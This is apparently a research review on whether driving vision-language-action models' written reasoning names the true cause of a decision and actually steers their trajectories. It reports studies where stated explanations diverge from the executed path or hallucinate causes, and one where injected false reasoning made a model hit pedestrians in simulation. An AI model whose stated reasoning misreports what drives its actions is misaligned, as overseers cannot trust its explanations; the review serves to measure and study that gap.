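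NVIDIA compared Alpamayo-R1 with the version that writes nothing in 75 simulated scenes of 20 seconds each. Alpamayo-R1 left the road in 11% of scenes, compared with 17% for the other version (a 35% reduction), and had close encounters with other road users in 3%, compared with 4% (a 25% reduction). The difference in close encounters is less certain than the off-road result, because it amounts to less than one scene in 75 and is smaller than the margins of error (plus or minus three points and two points). The two versions scored nearly the same, at 0.87 and 0.86 km between events, when only encounters for which the car was responsible were counted.

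These scenes provide little evidence about rare causes. NVIDIA chose them for dense interaction between road users, all of whom repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. It also excluded events that occurred after the car had strayed more than four metres from the recorded path, because the simulated images deteriorate there. If the recorded driver stayed on the motorway and the simulated car wrongly enters a closed ramp, the car soon passes that limit, so a crash among the cones might not be counted.

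The reinforcement learning results are another reason to judge explanations and driving separately. Rewarding only the match with the label raised the reasoning score from 3.1 to 4.5, but the path error rose slightly, from 2.12 to 2.19 metres, and agreement between trace and path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85 and cut the path error to 1.92 metres. Because training rewarded the reasoning score, its rise mainly shows that the training worked as intended.

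### When the labeller has seen the future

NVIDIA's labelling model receives the six seconds after the keyframe along with the driver's path, because the two seconds of history often allow several sensible decisions. Without the later data, the labeller could guess wrongly and explain a manoeuvre the driver never made. The prompt restricts causes to the history, but the labeller chooses them with the driver's manoeuvre already in its input.

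The labelling prompt in *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by giving the recorded path precedence over all other evidence. The dataset contains 20,000 clips of difficult scenes that the driverless-car company Motional recorded in American cities, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts the explanations. If the images or traffic controls seem to conflict with the path, Gemini must interpret the scene in whatever way makes the path reasonable. For example, if a driver missed an officer's raised arm and drove on, Gemini would have to read the arm as a wave to proceed, or ignore it. Human experts then review the drafts. They agreed with about 85% of the decision labels before correcting errors and dropping cases they could not settle.

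In *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people rate explanations that a model wrote with and without access to the car's future path. The raters found severe hallucinations in 50% of the explanations written with the path and 29% of those written without it. One explanation justified a turn by citing a nonexistent sign that made the turn compulsory. The raters preferred the explanation written without the path in 60.5% of pairs and the one written with it in 24%. Access to the path reduced quality mainly in scenes where the cause was hard to work out, and rare causes are likely to occur in such scenes. NVIDIA's separate history window may reduce the problem, but the labeller could still invent a cause to fit the known path. Hiding the path is also only a partial remedy, since 29% of the explanations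 written without it contained severe hallucinations.

The same researchers applied the idea to the driving model's own reasoning. The model describes the scene and commits to a decision before it sees a list of possible paths, then picks the path that fits. This change of order raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 28.1% to 56.6% on 500 demanding scenes, with no extra training.

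Using reinforcement learning to reward the right choice of path then raised accuracy to 76.4%, but a score for how faithfully the reasoning reflected the scene hardly moved, from 0.431 to 0.442. Adding a second reward, which compared the reasoning with a checklist of evidence for each scene, raised that score to 0.658. In the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, rewarding the right path was enough to raise the faithfulness score from 0.738 to 0.805, and the checklist added little more. Rewarding the right action therefore does not always improve the stated cause much. The checklist cannot correct every omission either, because another model writes it in advance and can include only the causes it has detected.

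### What agreement with a label is worth

Huang, Liu and colleagues trained a small planner on the nuReasoning clips, with and without the reasoning labels. Its planning score was 64.98 out of 100 when trained on paths alone and 73.09 when trained with every kind of label. The planner wrote no text at test time, so the labels must have improved what it computes internally.

Labels explaining the driver's decision raised the score to 70.91 by themselves, but labels that mainly describe where objects are and how they move raised it nearly as much, to 70.64. The improvement therefore does not mean that the model learned the causes of the driver's decisions. Another version, which wrote out its reasoning before planning, scored 70.23 and took about 8.5 times as long per scene as the version with decision labels alone. All these scores come from open-loop tests.

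Huang, Liu and colleagues warn that a good explanation score shows agreement with a verified account of what the driver did, and is not evidence that the model has recovered the causal process behind the decision. They also observe that a trace can share many words with the label and propose a plausible action, yet disagree with the label about the main constraint. At the ramp, "keep lane and maintain speed because of the car ahead" would overlap heavily with "keep lane and maintain speed because of the cones ahead".

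Their counterfactual labels do not close this gap. The labels classify alternative manoeuvres in the same scene as safe, suboptimal or unsafe, but nobody carried out those manoeuvres and the scene never changes. A model can therefore learn that entering the ramp is unsafe without training on an example of the ramp with the cones removed.

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorReasoning*, try to tie explanations to the image. Annotators mark at most five decision-critical elements in a frame from Waymo's public dataset of long-tail driving and rank them by influence. Each element then gets an outline and a sentence about what it implies for the car. A model trained on these labels has to locate the elements it mentions, such as traffic cones, which makes it harder to rely on a stock phrase.

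The dataset holds 395,379 such elements from only 2,492 clips, or about 159 per clip, so many must be the same object in successive frames. A closed road that stays in view for 20 seconds can supply about 200 labelled frames, but they all show a single event, with the same arrangement of cones in the same light. To offset the imbalance, Bao and colleagues give rare attribute values more weight in the loss and show the model frames with rare element states more often. The comparison they report removes the visual grounding, but its treatment of the weighting is unclear, so the effect of the extra weight is unknown.

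Eight models were tested on 456 frames before and after training on the new labels. Qwen3-VL-8B found 10% of the marked elements before training and 79% after, though some of the gain may come from learning the required format. Errors in the five-second path fell by 7.84 metres on average, with most of the drop coming from general-purpose models that had planned very badly. For two NVIDIA driving models, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, the errors fell by 0.40 and 0.55 metres.

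Bao and colleagues scored the stated causes by having GPT-5.5 make two yes-or-no judgements about each explanation, one on the cause and one on its effect on the car. They publish only the average, on a scale of 0 to 1. Across the eight models, this average rose by 0.31 for explanations of the overall decision. Alpamayo-1.5 rose from 0.61 to 0.80, but Alpamayo-R1 only from 0.60 to 0.61.

Because the score averages separate judgements of cause and effect, a generic explanation can earn half marks by getting only the effect right. If Alpamayo-R1 always got the effect right, its score of 0.61 would mean that it named the right cause in only 22% of cases. By the same reasoning, Alpamayo-1.5 must have named the right cause in at least 60% of cases. The true figures could be much higher, and calculating them would require the separate judgements.

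### More data, and more of one kind

NVIDIA has also expanded its labels. The model card for *Alpamayo 1* (2025), the new name for Alpamayo-R1, lists 700,000 reasoning traces and 80,000 hours of driving. The card for *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) lists about 3.7 million traces and 115,000 hours, which is more than five times as many traces but only about 1.4 times as much driving. If a closed ramp appears once in 1,000 hours, the newer recordings contain about 115 examples, up from 80. Denser labelling can still help if it covers events that earlier rounds skipped. NVIDIA also offers Alpamayo 2 Super as an automatic labeller, so events it fails to label may be missing from the datasets that others build with it.

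In a data-scaling study, NVIDIA trained its half-billion-parameter model on datasets of increasing size, keeping the number of training steps fixed. The average path error was 1.016 metres with 100,000 clips, 0.880 with 500,000 and 0.874 with two million, so the last fourfold increase in data reduced the error by six millimetres. A larger model or longer training might have made better use of the extra clips.

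Like average validation loss, this curve could fail to show progress on rare causes. If one test clip in 100,000 shows a closed ramp and the error on such clips falls by ten metres, the average error falls by only 0.1 millimetres.

Huang, Liu and colleagues come closer to varying the frequency of one type of scene. They randomly removed work-zone clips from their training data to reduce their share from 42.8% to 20%, which implies a cut from roughly 7,300 clips to 2,400. Yet accuracy on multiple-choice questions about driving decisions and traffic rules in work zones fell only from 79.4% to 79.1%.

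The model did get worse at other tasks. It correctly located 35.2% of objects in work zones, down from 46.6%, and 33.0% elsewhere, down from 46.0%. The similar drop in both places suggests that losing more than a quarter of the dataset's clips did more harm than the shortage of work zones in particular. The overall planning score fell from 73.09 to 68.12, and Huang, Liu and colleagues caution that they cannot separate the two effects.

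Neither experiment tests a single named cause on its own. NVIDIA varied the total amount of data, and "work zone" covers lane shifts, roadside workers, maintenance vehicles and hand signals as well as closed roads. The work-zone experiment also compares only two amounts of data, both in the thousands of clips. It suggests that a model can still answer questions about a well-covered category when two thirds of the examples are removed, but this is weak evidence about a cause with ten examples or none.

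## Whether models identify the cause when asked

A model may recognise the cones as the reason to stay on the motorway without mentioning them in its reasoning trace, because its training labels may have taught it to write about something else. Researchers can check by asking it. Chembu and colleagues put the 7,285 questions in their benchmark, CausalDriveBench, to ten driving models and three general-purpose vision-language models, which take in images and text but have no specialised driving training. The best model answered 70.6% correctly. Random guessing would score 45.8%, and four of the 13 models scored lower.

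### Four levels of question

The questions build on the removal test, which sorts the visible things in a scene into active causes, dormant things that could soon become causes, and distractors. The test can miss causes that overlap. If a red light and a stationary car ahead would each make the self-driving car stop, removing only one doesn't change what it does, so the labelling rules count both as active causes.

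Three of the four levels come from Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. Chembu and colleagues added a lower level, discovery, at which the model must identify what is affecting the car now. Association questions ask whether things that appear together are connected, such as whether a large lorry on a parallel road explains the car's speed. Intervention questions ask what would happen after a change, such as the light turning red or the parked car disappearing. Counterfactual questions ask whether the car would have done the same thing if the past had been different. The answer depends on the scene. For example, a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry would have stayed there even if its light had been green.

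### How the labels were made

The scenes come from nuScenes, a public dataset of 20-second recordings from Boston and Singapore. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 drafted graphs of what was affecting the car, using images from four cameras at four moments, an overhead map, and the positions and exact speeds of nearby road users. Human reviewers checked all 3,189 graphs and corrected 46% of them, most often because the model had labelled a distractor as a cause.

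Language models then wrote the questions from the corrected graphs of 815 varied scenes. A new annotator answered 365 of the questions without seeing the official answers and disagreed with them on only three. The labels for dormant things are less reliable. Two people independently labelled 50 scenes, and their agreement was 0.91 on distractors and 0.87 on active causes but only 0.63 on dormant things, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

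The benchmark's main limitation for studying rare causes is that nuScenes consists mostly of ordinary city driving. A model could do well on this test of causal understanding and still fail the first time it encounters a closed ramp. Chembu and colleagues also discarded samples with no other road user nearby, which would exclude a closed ramp on an empty road.

Their categories also fit rare causes awkwardly. They class cones as road obstacles, defined as "requiring only spatial avoidance", although a separate label can record that an object blocks the way. A police officer directing traffic can move freely like a road user and imposes a rule like a traffic light, but the scheme has no category for things that do both.

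### Picking a cause from a list

The questions that come closest to asking a model to name a cause are multiple choice, with four options. One asks what is allowing the car to turn left, and the options are the green signal, a tanker lorry that has left a gap, a car behind, and an empty crossing. The table shows the percentage of questions that six of the models answered correctly, overall and for three question types.

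| Model | All questions | Picks the active cause from four options | Picks "none of these" when nothing is affecting the car | Rejects a conspicuous distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general-purpose) | 70.6 | 86.8 | 92.8 | 69.8 |
| ImpromptuVLA | 69.3 | 87.5 | 21.7 | 58.6 |
| OpenREAD | 63.8 | 87.9 | 76.3 | 41.0 |
| Orion | 57.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.1 |
| RecogDrive | 54.3 | 87.6 | 48.4 | 29.1 |
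| Alpamayo-1.5 | 36.9 | 47.2 | 27.8 | 16.7 |
| Random guessing | 45.8 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Four of these models picked the active cause about 87% of the time. But in scenes where nothing was affecting the car, ImpromptuVLA still picked a cause most of the time and did slightly worse than guessing, so its giving a cause doesn't show that it has found one.

### Format or ignorance

A model that can identify the cause may still score low if its answers are in the wrong format. Chembu and colleagues' software looks for "yes", "no" or a letter, and marks an answer wrong if it cannot parse it. Orion scored zero on every question with lettered options, and they attribute this to the format problem. On yes-or-no questions alone, it scored 68.7%, the fourth-best result.

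Alpamayo-1.5 probably also understands more about driving than a score of 36.9% suggests. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), it scored 74.2 on LingoQA, a benchmark of questions about driving video in which a judge model grades free-text answers. NVIDIA lists 72.2 for Qwen3-VL 32B, a general-purpose model about three times as large.

Some models also seem to favour one answer. The right answer is "no" when the question is whether removing a distractor would change the car's behaviour. SimLingo, another driving model, got only 24% of these questions right, where random guessing would get half. It got 72% right on questions about two independent influences on the car. Chembu and colleagues attribute high scores on that type to a tendency to answer "no", but this tendency would also have produced high scores on the distractor questions. A tendency to answer "yes" fits both results better.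 Across the 13 models, published scores for independent influences and for rejecting conspicuous distractors have a correlation of about −0.89, so models that do well on one type tend to do badly on the other.

Answer format explains less about the scores of the top-ranked models. Cosmos-Reason-2 clearly produces readable answers, since it answered every multiple-choice question of one type correctly, but it scored only 58.5% on yes-or-no questions about whether the car would have behaved the same if an active cause had been different. No model scored above 67.6% on those questions.

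The written explanations support the same conclusion. Two judge models graded them from 0 to 2 on several qualities, and all 13 models did worst at recognising that a cause's effect depends on other conditions, averaging 0.54. Orion's explanations averaged only 0.19 across all the qualities, although it answered 57.3% of the questions correctly. Problems with format and answering habits could account for much of the gap between the weakest and strongest models, but they do not explain why the strongest have so much difficulty with counterfactuals.

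### What driving training costs

Chembu and colleagues compared each of four driving models with the general-purpose model they treat as its starting point. All four driving models scored lower: OpenREAD by 2 percentage points, RecogDrive by 9, UniDrive-VLA by 11 and Alpamayo-1.5 by 34. The researchers suspect that the rewards used in reinforcement learning contributed to the lower scores. Alpamayo's rewards include agreement between its reasoning trace and its path, which could tie its explanations to typical driving. OpenREAD's training rewards correct answers separately from the path.

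This is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on three models, and nobody retrained any of them with a different reward. RecogDrive's counterpart is also a later version of the model RecogDrive was built on. Training on driving may also make a model worse at following the benchmark's answer format, in which case the 34 points overstate the loss of causal understanding.

### Do the errors favour common causes?

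If rarity is the problem, wrong answers should lean towards familiar causes. The published results cannot show whether they do, because they give scores by question type and causal status, not by type of object, such as traffic light or cone. Eight of the ten driving models did worse on distractors than on active causes, by 9 to 24 points. Chembu and colleagues conclude that driving training makes models treat whatever stands out as the cause, but a tendency to answer "yes" would produce the same gap. The labelling rules also allow only road users as distractors, so any distractor a model wrongly accepts as a cause must be a vehicle or a person. The researchers recorded each object's category, so they could recalculate the scores by category and compare them with how often each category appears in driving data.

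The wording of a question can also favour a common cause. Asked what is allowing a left turn, someone who had seen no images could guess a green signal, because that is the usual reason. The guess would be wrong if an officer were waving cars through a red light.

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduces DriveBench, a benchmark that can expose such guesses. It contains 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about perception, prediction, planning and explanation. It has 17 settings, including clean images, corrupted images and text alone. If a model answers equally well with and without the images, its answers come from the wording or from general knowledge, however plausible they sound. Chembu and colleagues publish no text-only scores for their questions, so it is unclear how much of the 87% comes from such guesses.

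### Explaining unusual events in free text

NVIDIA's reasoning benchmark comes closer to testing rare causes, and models cannot guess from a list of answers. According to NVIDIA's *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026), the organisers searched a large collection of driving data for unusual events, including work zones and emergency scenes. The model receives a clip from several cameras and writes a free-form explanation of which road users matter, what makes the situation difficult and what the car should do. A judge model estimates the probability that the explanation matches a hidden reference. The score is the average probability over all events, and the ranking uses only the first explanation a model submits for each event.

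NVIDIA lists a score of 0.433 for Alpamayo 2 Super, 0.414 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 0.502 for OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.5. These scores don't measure the share of causes each model named, because 0.433 could come from near-certain matches on 43% of events or doubtful matches on all of them, and an explanation can lose marks for recommending the wrong manoeuvre after naming the right cause. GPT-5.5 scored highest even though NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on millions of explanations in the same style as the references.

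The test has only 260 events, after NVIDIA removed 24 in October 2026 because another dataset contained human annotations for them. If the published scores used all 284, the sampling error on each could be as large as 0.03. The difference between the two Alpamayo models could therefore be due to chance, but GPT-5.5's lead is more likely to be real.

NVIDIA also reports that Alpamayo 2 Super scored 79.2 on LingoQA, the highest of 37 models. It gives no LingoQA score for GPT-5.5, so this result can only tentatively suggest that the driving model is strong on ordinary scenes and weak on unusual ones. The benchmark also doesn't record how often each cause appeared in a model's training data. An event that is unusual in the collection as a whole can still have many examples in the training set.

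### Teaching models to reason about what might have been

Counterfactual questions are difficult even for the best models, and one remedy is to train models on counterfactual reasoning. Oh and Lee (2026) tried this in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, using videos of road accidents and five small open models with one to seven billion parameters. Each model had to report whether an accident had occurred, describe the scene and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep speed. A second version of each model also learned to reason, before choosing, about how the accident would not have happened without its cause.

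The extra reasoning mostly made the models more likely to report danger. With it, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly identified 76% of accidents, up from 61%, but only 33% of clips without an accident, down from 49%. The average of the two figures was 54% with the reasoning and 55% without. This average also changed by no more than about a point in three of the other models, and it rose by nearly four points in the fourth.

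Their decisions shifted in the same direction. On videos of normal driving, Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose to stop or slow down 69% of the time with counterfactual training and 25% without. Oh and Lee found that the shift persisted after reinforcement learning. In a separate test on recorded city driving, they looked at cases where the human driver had moved at least half a metre sideways. A model trained without counterfactual reasoning planned such a movement in 19% of these cases, and one trained with it did so in 6%.

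This training seems to have replaced one default with another. Stopping more readily would help at a junction where an officer has raised an arm, but at the closed ramp it could leave the car stationary on a motorway. The models also showed little sign of identifying the cause. Hiding the object that caused the accident changed the counterfactually trained Qwen model's decision in 52% of clips, and hiding irrelevant objects changed it in 55%. People, by contrast, changed their decisions mainly when the cause was hidden. These models are small and unstable, so they may be a poor guide to larger ones, and Oh and Lee leave open whether specialised driving models would behave the same way.

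### From answers to paths

Chembu and colleagues also tested whether a model that can answer a question about a changed scene can plan a suitable path through it. For 1,000 of the questions, a language model drew a reference path for the changed scene, and software checked whether the path hit anything or left the road. The driving model then received the original images with a written description of the change, such as a pedestrian having stepped onto the crossing.

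Most models adapted badly. UniDrive-VLA had the lowest average path error in the original scenes, 0.68 metres, but its error rose to 2.90 metres on the intervention questions. Orion's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and RecogDrive's in 89.0%. WiseAD did best, changing its path suitably in 48.7% of cases, although it had answered only 39% of the questions correctly.

Across the 13 models, question scores had almost no correlation with path error in the original scenes, but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. The test also disadvantages a policy that relies on its cameras, because the text describes a pedestrian who is absent from the images. A policy that ignores the description might still brake for a real pedestrian.

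In a smaller experiment, Chembu and colleagues replaced the models' own reasoning with invented reasons. They tested four models on one scene, in which the car accelerates through a green light. One invented reason was that the light had turned red and the car must brake at once. Others described a pedestrian nearing the crossing or called for a left turn, a right turn or faster acceleration. None of these reasons noticeably changed any of the paths as long as the models had the camera images.

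That result alone is not alarming, since a car should not brake for an invented red light when its cameras show a green one. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the images hidden. OpenREAD's paths then followed the invented reasons, and followed them more closely when its record of the car's past motion was hidden too. Alpamayo-1.5's paths did not respond to the reasons even with both the images and the motion record hidden, so at least in this scene it planned its path without using the reason it was given.

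## Whether the stated cause affects the trajectory

A policy that writes "cones close the exit ramp, continue to the next exit" may name the right cause without the sentence affecting where the car goes. In one scene, Chembu and colleagues gave Alpamayo-1.5 and OpenREAD invented reasons, which barely changed the models' paths as long as they had the camera images. Larger experiments show that the text's influence is often weak and varies widely between models.

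### Two routes from the cameras to the path

A VLA generates a reasoning trace z from its observations o, and then a path a from both. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, write this as p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) × p(a | z, o). Because the last term is conditioned on o as well as z, the model can plan the path from the camera images, the car's recent motion and the route instruction without using the trace.

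Training does little to prevent this, because the route instruction is another substitute that nearly always works. The path generator can learn to follow that instruction while the text generator learns from its labels to mention cones. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of reasoning in driving models, also describes designs in which the text and path come from shared visual features and the path does not explicitly depend on the text. Engineers choose these designs because long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving.

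Foutter and colleagues call reasoning functional if it improves the driving and faithful if it reflects the process that selects the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. The small planner trained on nuReasoning's labels is an extreme case, because training with explanations improved its driving even though it wrote none at test time.

Two experiments can test whether the trajectory depends on the stated cause. In one, researchers hold the images fixed and edit the trace, for example from "cones close the exit" to "the exit is open, take it". If the car still stays on the motorway, its path doesn't depend on that sentence. In the other, they erase the cones from the images and run the whole model again to create a counterfactual pair. If the text and path both change, both depend on the cones, but the model may have computed the path directly from the images rather than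 from the text.

### Editing the text while the images stay fixed

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026), a study from the South Korean university KAIST, reports the text experiment on four models. AutoVLA generates its text and path as one sequence of tokens. ORION compresses its reasoning into a single token that conditions a separate planner. In Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo-1.5, a path generator draws on the language model's internal state. According to Manalu and colleagues, the R1 version they tested was trained only on labelled examples, while 1.5 was also trained with reinforcement learning. They used 799 scenes from DriveLM, a set of questions and answers about nuScenes recordings, and 349 from NVIDIA's public driving data.

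The researchers edited each trace in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with meaningless filler of the same length, or swapped in a decision from another scene. They also had a language model rewrite the decision, so that "nudge left" around a lorry became "nudge right". Finally, they used a fixed template to negate the decision, which turned stopping for a pedestrian into driving on because the way is clear.

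A path can shift slightly after any change of wording, even one that preserves the meaning. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each trace and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase. For edit T in scene s, the effect is

Δ_T(s) = D(a_T(s), a_self(s)) − D(a_para(s), a_self(s))

Here a_self is the path that follows the model's own text, a_T the path after the edit, a_para the path after the paraphrase, and D the average displacement between two paths.

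In an example with invented numbers, the model's own trace at the ramp is "continue past the exit because cones close it". Changing this to "take the exit because it is open" moves the path by 0.9 metres on average, while the paraphrase "cones block the exit, so drive on" moves it by 0.3 metres. The effect of the changed meaning is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 metres. If blanking all the cameras moves this model's paths by 3 metres, the changed meaning has 0.6 ÷ 3 = 20% of that effect. If the paraphrase had moved the path by 1 metre, the result would be −0.1 metres, which would give no evidence that the meaning affected the path.

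The table gives the average effect of each edit as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras.

| Model and scenes | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
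| Alpamayo-1.5, NVIDIA | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

AutoVLA and ORION respond more to whether they have a proper text than to the decision in it. Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to the decision. Deleting its text affects the path no more than paraphrasing it, but a contradictory decision does change the path. Plausibly, the text it generates usually repeats what the path generator already has from the images, so the text adds something only when it disagrees with the images.

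A rough calculation suggests that 19% of the effect of blinding the car is a small change, which the percentage alone can't show because blinding is such an extreme comparison. Over the 6.4 seconds of an Alpamayo path, a car that brakes at 2 m/s² from 10 m/s is on average 13.5 metres behind one that holds its speed. The largest average effect on Alpamayo-1.5 was 0.64 metres. Some edits concerned only a nudge within the lane, which would shift the path by a metre or two even if it followed the text completely. The average could also come from a few large responses, because full compliance with one braking edit in 20 would produce about the same figure as a slight shift in every scene.

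The experiment measures how much the path depends on the text, but it provides little evidence about whether that dependence is desirable, because ignoring text that contradicts the cameras can be the right response.

### Erasing the object that the model named

For the image experiment, Manalu and colleagues looked for traces that named a single removable object, such as a stopped lorry. They marked the object in every frame and camera view and erased it. To choose an erasing program, they asked five people to rate the results of three. They used the one that also removes shadows and reflections, which scored 4.61 out of 5. They discarded scenes where signs of the object remained, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

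None of the new traces treated the erased object as still present, but the paths did not always carry out the manoeuvre in the new trace. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original trace described nudging right around a stopped lorry. With the lorry erased, the new trace described nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how many such mismatches occurred or how much the paths changed on average, so the experiment is much stronger evidence that the text follows the images than that the path does not follow them.

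An unchanged path is also not always a fault, because a second cause, such as a red light, may call for the same response.

The way scenes were selected limits how far the result applies to rare causes. Researchers could erase only objects that the model had named, so the sample would never include a scene in which the policy wrote "road clear" and drove at the cones. Erasing an object also tends to make a scene more ordinary, whereas a rare cause adds something unusual that makes the ordinary path wrong.

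### Agreement without dependence

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the car's path matched the text when the text was not edited. When AutoVLA stated a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes and 66 of 74 NVIDIA scenes. The path matched the stated side in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo-1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, about the rate expected by chance.

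AutoVLA's paths agree best with its stated direction, but rewriting its decision has a smaller effect than in either Alpamayo model. Shared visual features would explain this. If the road plainly turns left, the text generator and the path generator can both detect the turn, and their outputs will agree even if neither affects the other.

The Alpamayo figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. The researchers judged direction by the side on which a path ended, so a car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend may count as going right. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had people compare 150 of Alpamayo-1.5's traces with the scene and the path. They rejected 50 traces as unreliable, mostly because the images did not support the stated reason. The path matched the text in 74 of the other 100. Automatic judges detected mismatches better when given the path's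 position relative to its lane than when given raw coordinates.

Traces were less often reliable outside routine driving. Lane-keeping traces were reliable in 61 of 75 cases, compared with 16 of 42 for lane changes and 3 of 8 for yielding.

The explanation and the path can also both fail without either failure causing the other. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog, darkness or glare to the images of 1,996 scenes. When this changed Alpamayo-R1's explanation, its path moved about 5.3 times as far as when the explanation stayed the same. The researchers point out that both outputs may depend on the same damaged features. In one example, the model correctly explained that it was keeping distance from the car directly ahead. Under heavy noise, it gave an equally confident-sounding but generic explanation, that it was keeping the lane because no critical road user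 needed attention.

### When a false explanation moves the car

The strongest evidence that text can control a path comes from *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study from Uber that replaced models' reasoning while they drove in the CARLA simulator. When Alpamayo-1.5 received text about a nonexistent car on an empty road, after 5.9 seconds it had travelled 20.1 metres less than in matched runs with its own text. Text about a nonexistent pedestrian reduced the distance by 14.9 metres. When the researchers fed the model its own reasoning through the same procedure, its planned path did not change, so the procedure itself had no effect.

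Edited text may be unfamiliar input, because training pairs each trace with images that fit it. A sentence that contradicts the scene could therefore change the planned path because it is unfamiliar, regardless of its meaning. Paraphrasing does not fully control for this, since a paraphrase still fits the scene. The direction of the change is better evidence of whether the text's meaning affects the path. In Alpamayo-1.5, text about obstacles shortened the planned path and an instruction to accelerate lengthened it, as their meanings would suggest.

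ORION failed this test. An instruction to accelerate made it brake, and one of its own braking traces had the same effect with the words in random order. Repeating the word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect of the original trace. Yet ORION's actions had agreed with its text in at least 74% of cases at every distance and in every type of scene, which again shows that agreement is weak evidence that the actions depend on the text.

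CARLA's artificial images are unfamiliar to Alpamayo-1.5, and Nguyen and colleagues expect the text to have less influence when the images are real. That would fit the much smaller effects in the KAIST study. It doesn't explain why Chembu and colleagues found no effect even with the images hidden, but a single scene is too little evidence to settle the question.

If a model's reasoning text affects its trajectory, wrong text can cause a collision. Nguyen and colleagues placed a real obstacle in the road and gave Alpamayo-1.5 text saying that the road was clear and it should accelerate. With its own reasoning, the model always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane. A generic explanation can therefore cause a generic action,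 at least when the hazard is not visually prominent. In this respect, a few cones in the dark may resemble the pedestrian near the kerb more than the stopped car.

### The decoupling hypothesis

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) had earlier proposed that written reasoning is a by-product of training and does not determine the driving decision. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis. On their account, the model plans the path mainly from text inputs giving the car's speed, recent positions and route.

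One study tested whether a driving model's stated reasoning affects its trajectory. It used about 50,000 samples from nuPlan, a collection of real drives, with explanations written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to train versions of one model with different inputs and outputs. The full version scored 92.4 out of 100 in simulated driving over three seconds. A version that wrote no reasoning scored 92.6, and one with neither reasoning nor images scored 92.5. Without the text about motion and route, the score fell to 79.2, even with reasoning and images.

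Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models does not show whether a finished model's path depends on its text. However, Song and colleagues also intervened on finished models. When they replaced the decision in the full version's trace with an incompatible one, that model's score fell by only 0.2 points. They also mirrored the sideways part of the car's past motion, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The path of a version with further reinforcement learning then reversed direction, but its trace still gave reasons for the correct manoeuvre in every sample they inspected.

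The test is the weak point in the evidence. A blind model scored 92.5, so almost nothing in those three seconds required vision, and reasoning about the scene could do little to improve the score. The hypothesis is well supported for these models in ordinary driving, but it is too strong as a general rule because Alpamayo-1.5 does respond to the meaning of its text.

Planning only from the car's recent motion and route instruction would be most harmful at a closed ramp, where neither input contains information about the cones. A policy that plans this way takes the exit even if its reasoning trace mentions the closure.

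### Stated and executed actions in rare scenes

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) examines the question in less ordinary scenes. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios from south-west Germany, including road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. In some, an obstacle makes the driving instruction impossible to follow, as the cones do at the ramp. The researchers chose many of the categories because they are uncommon in nuScenes, so the scenes may not be rare in a given model's training data.

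The coherence score is the share of intended actions in a trace that match the path. Software extracts four actions from each trace: one for steering and one for acceleration in the first three seconds, and one of each in the last two. A scenario is fully coherent if all four match. Across ten reasoning models, the share of fully coherent scenarios ranged from 3% to 50%.

This standard is strict, since all four actions would match in only 41% of scenarios if each matched independently 80% of the time. The score does not test whether the stated reason is correct. If the plan in the trace is to keep lane and speed and the path does so, the two are fully coherent even if the road ahead is closed.

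A separate multi-manoeuvre score rates the path from 0 to 10 by comparing it with three reference paths per scene. A path like the expert's scores up to 10, the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed up to 7, and a reasonable manoeuvre that doesn't follow the instruction up to 4. Leaving the road scores 1 and a crash scores 0. The score falls with distance from the reference and with jerky or winding movement. In simulated scenes it correlated at 0.59 with a closed-loop driving score, somewhat more strongly than displacement error did (−0.45), though neither correlation is strong.

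The table covers the four models built for driving. The last column shows how often the stated actions scored better than the executed path when the two disagreed, excluding ties.

| Model | Planning score | Planning score without reasoning | Fully coherent scenarios | Stated actions better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 29% | 86% |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 39% | 80% |
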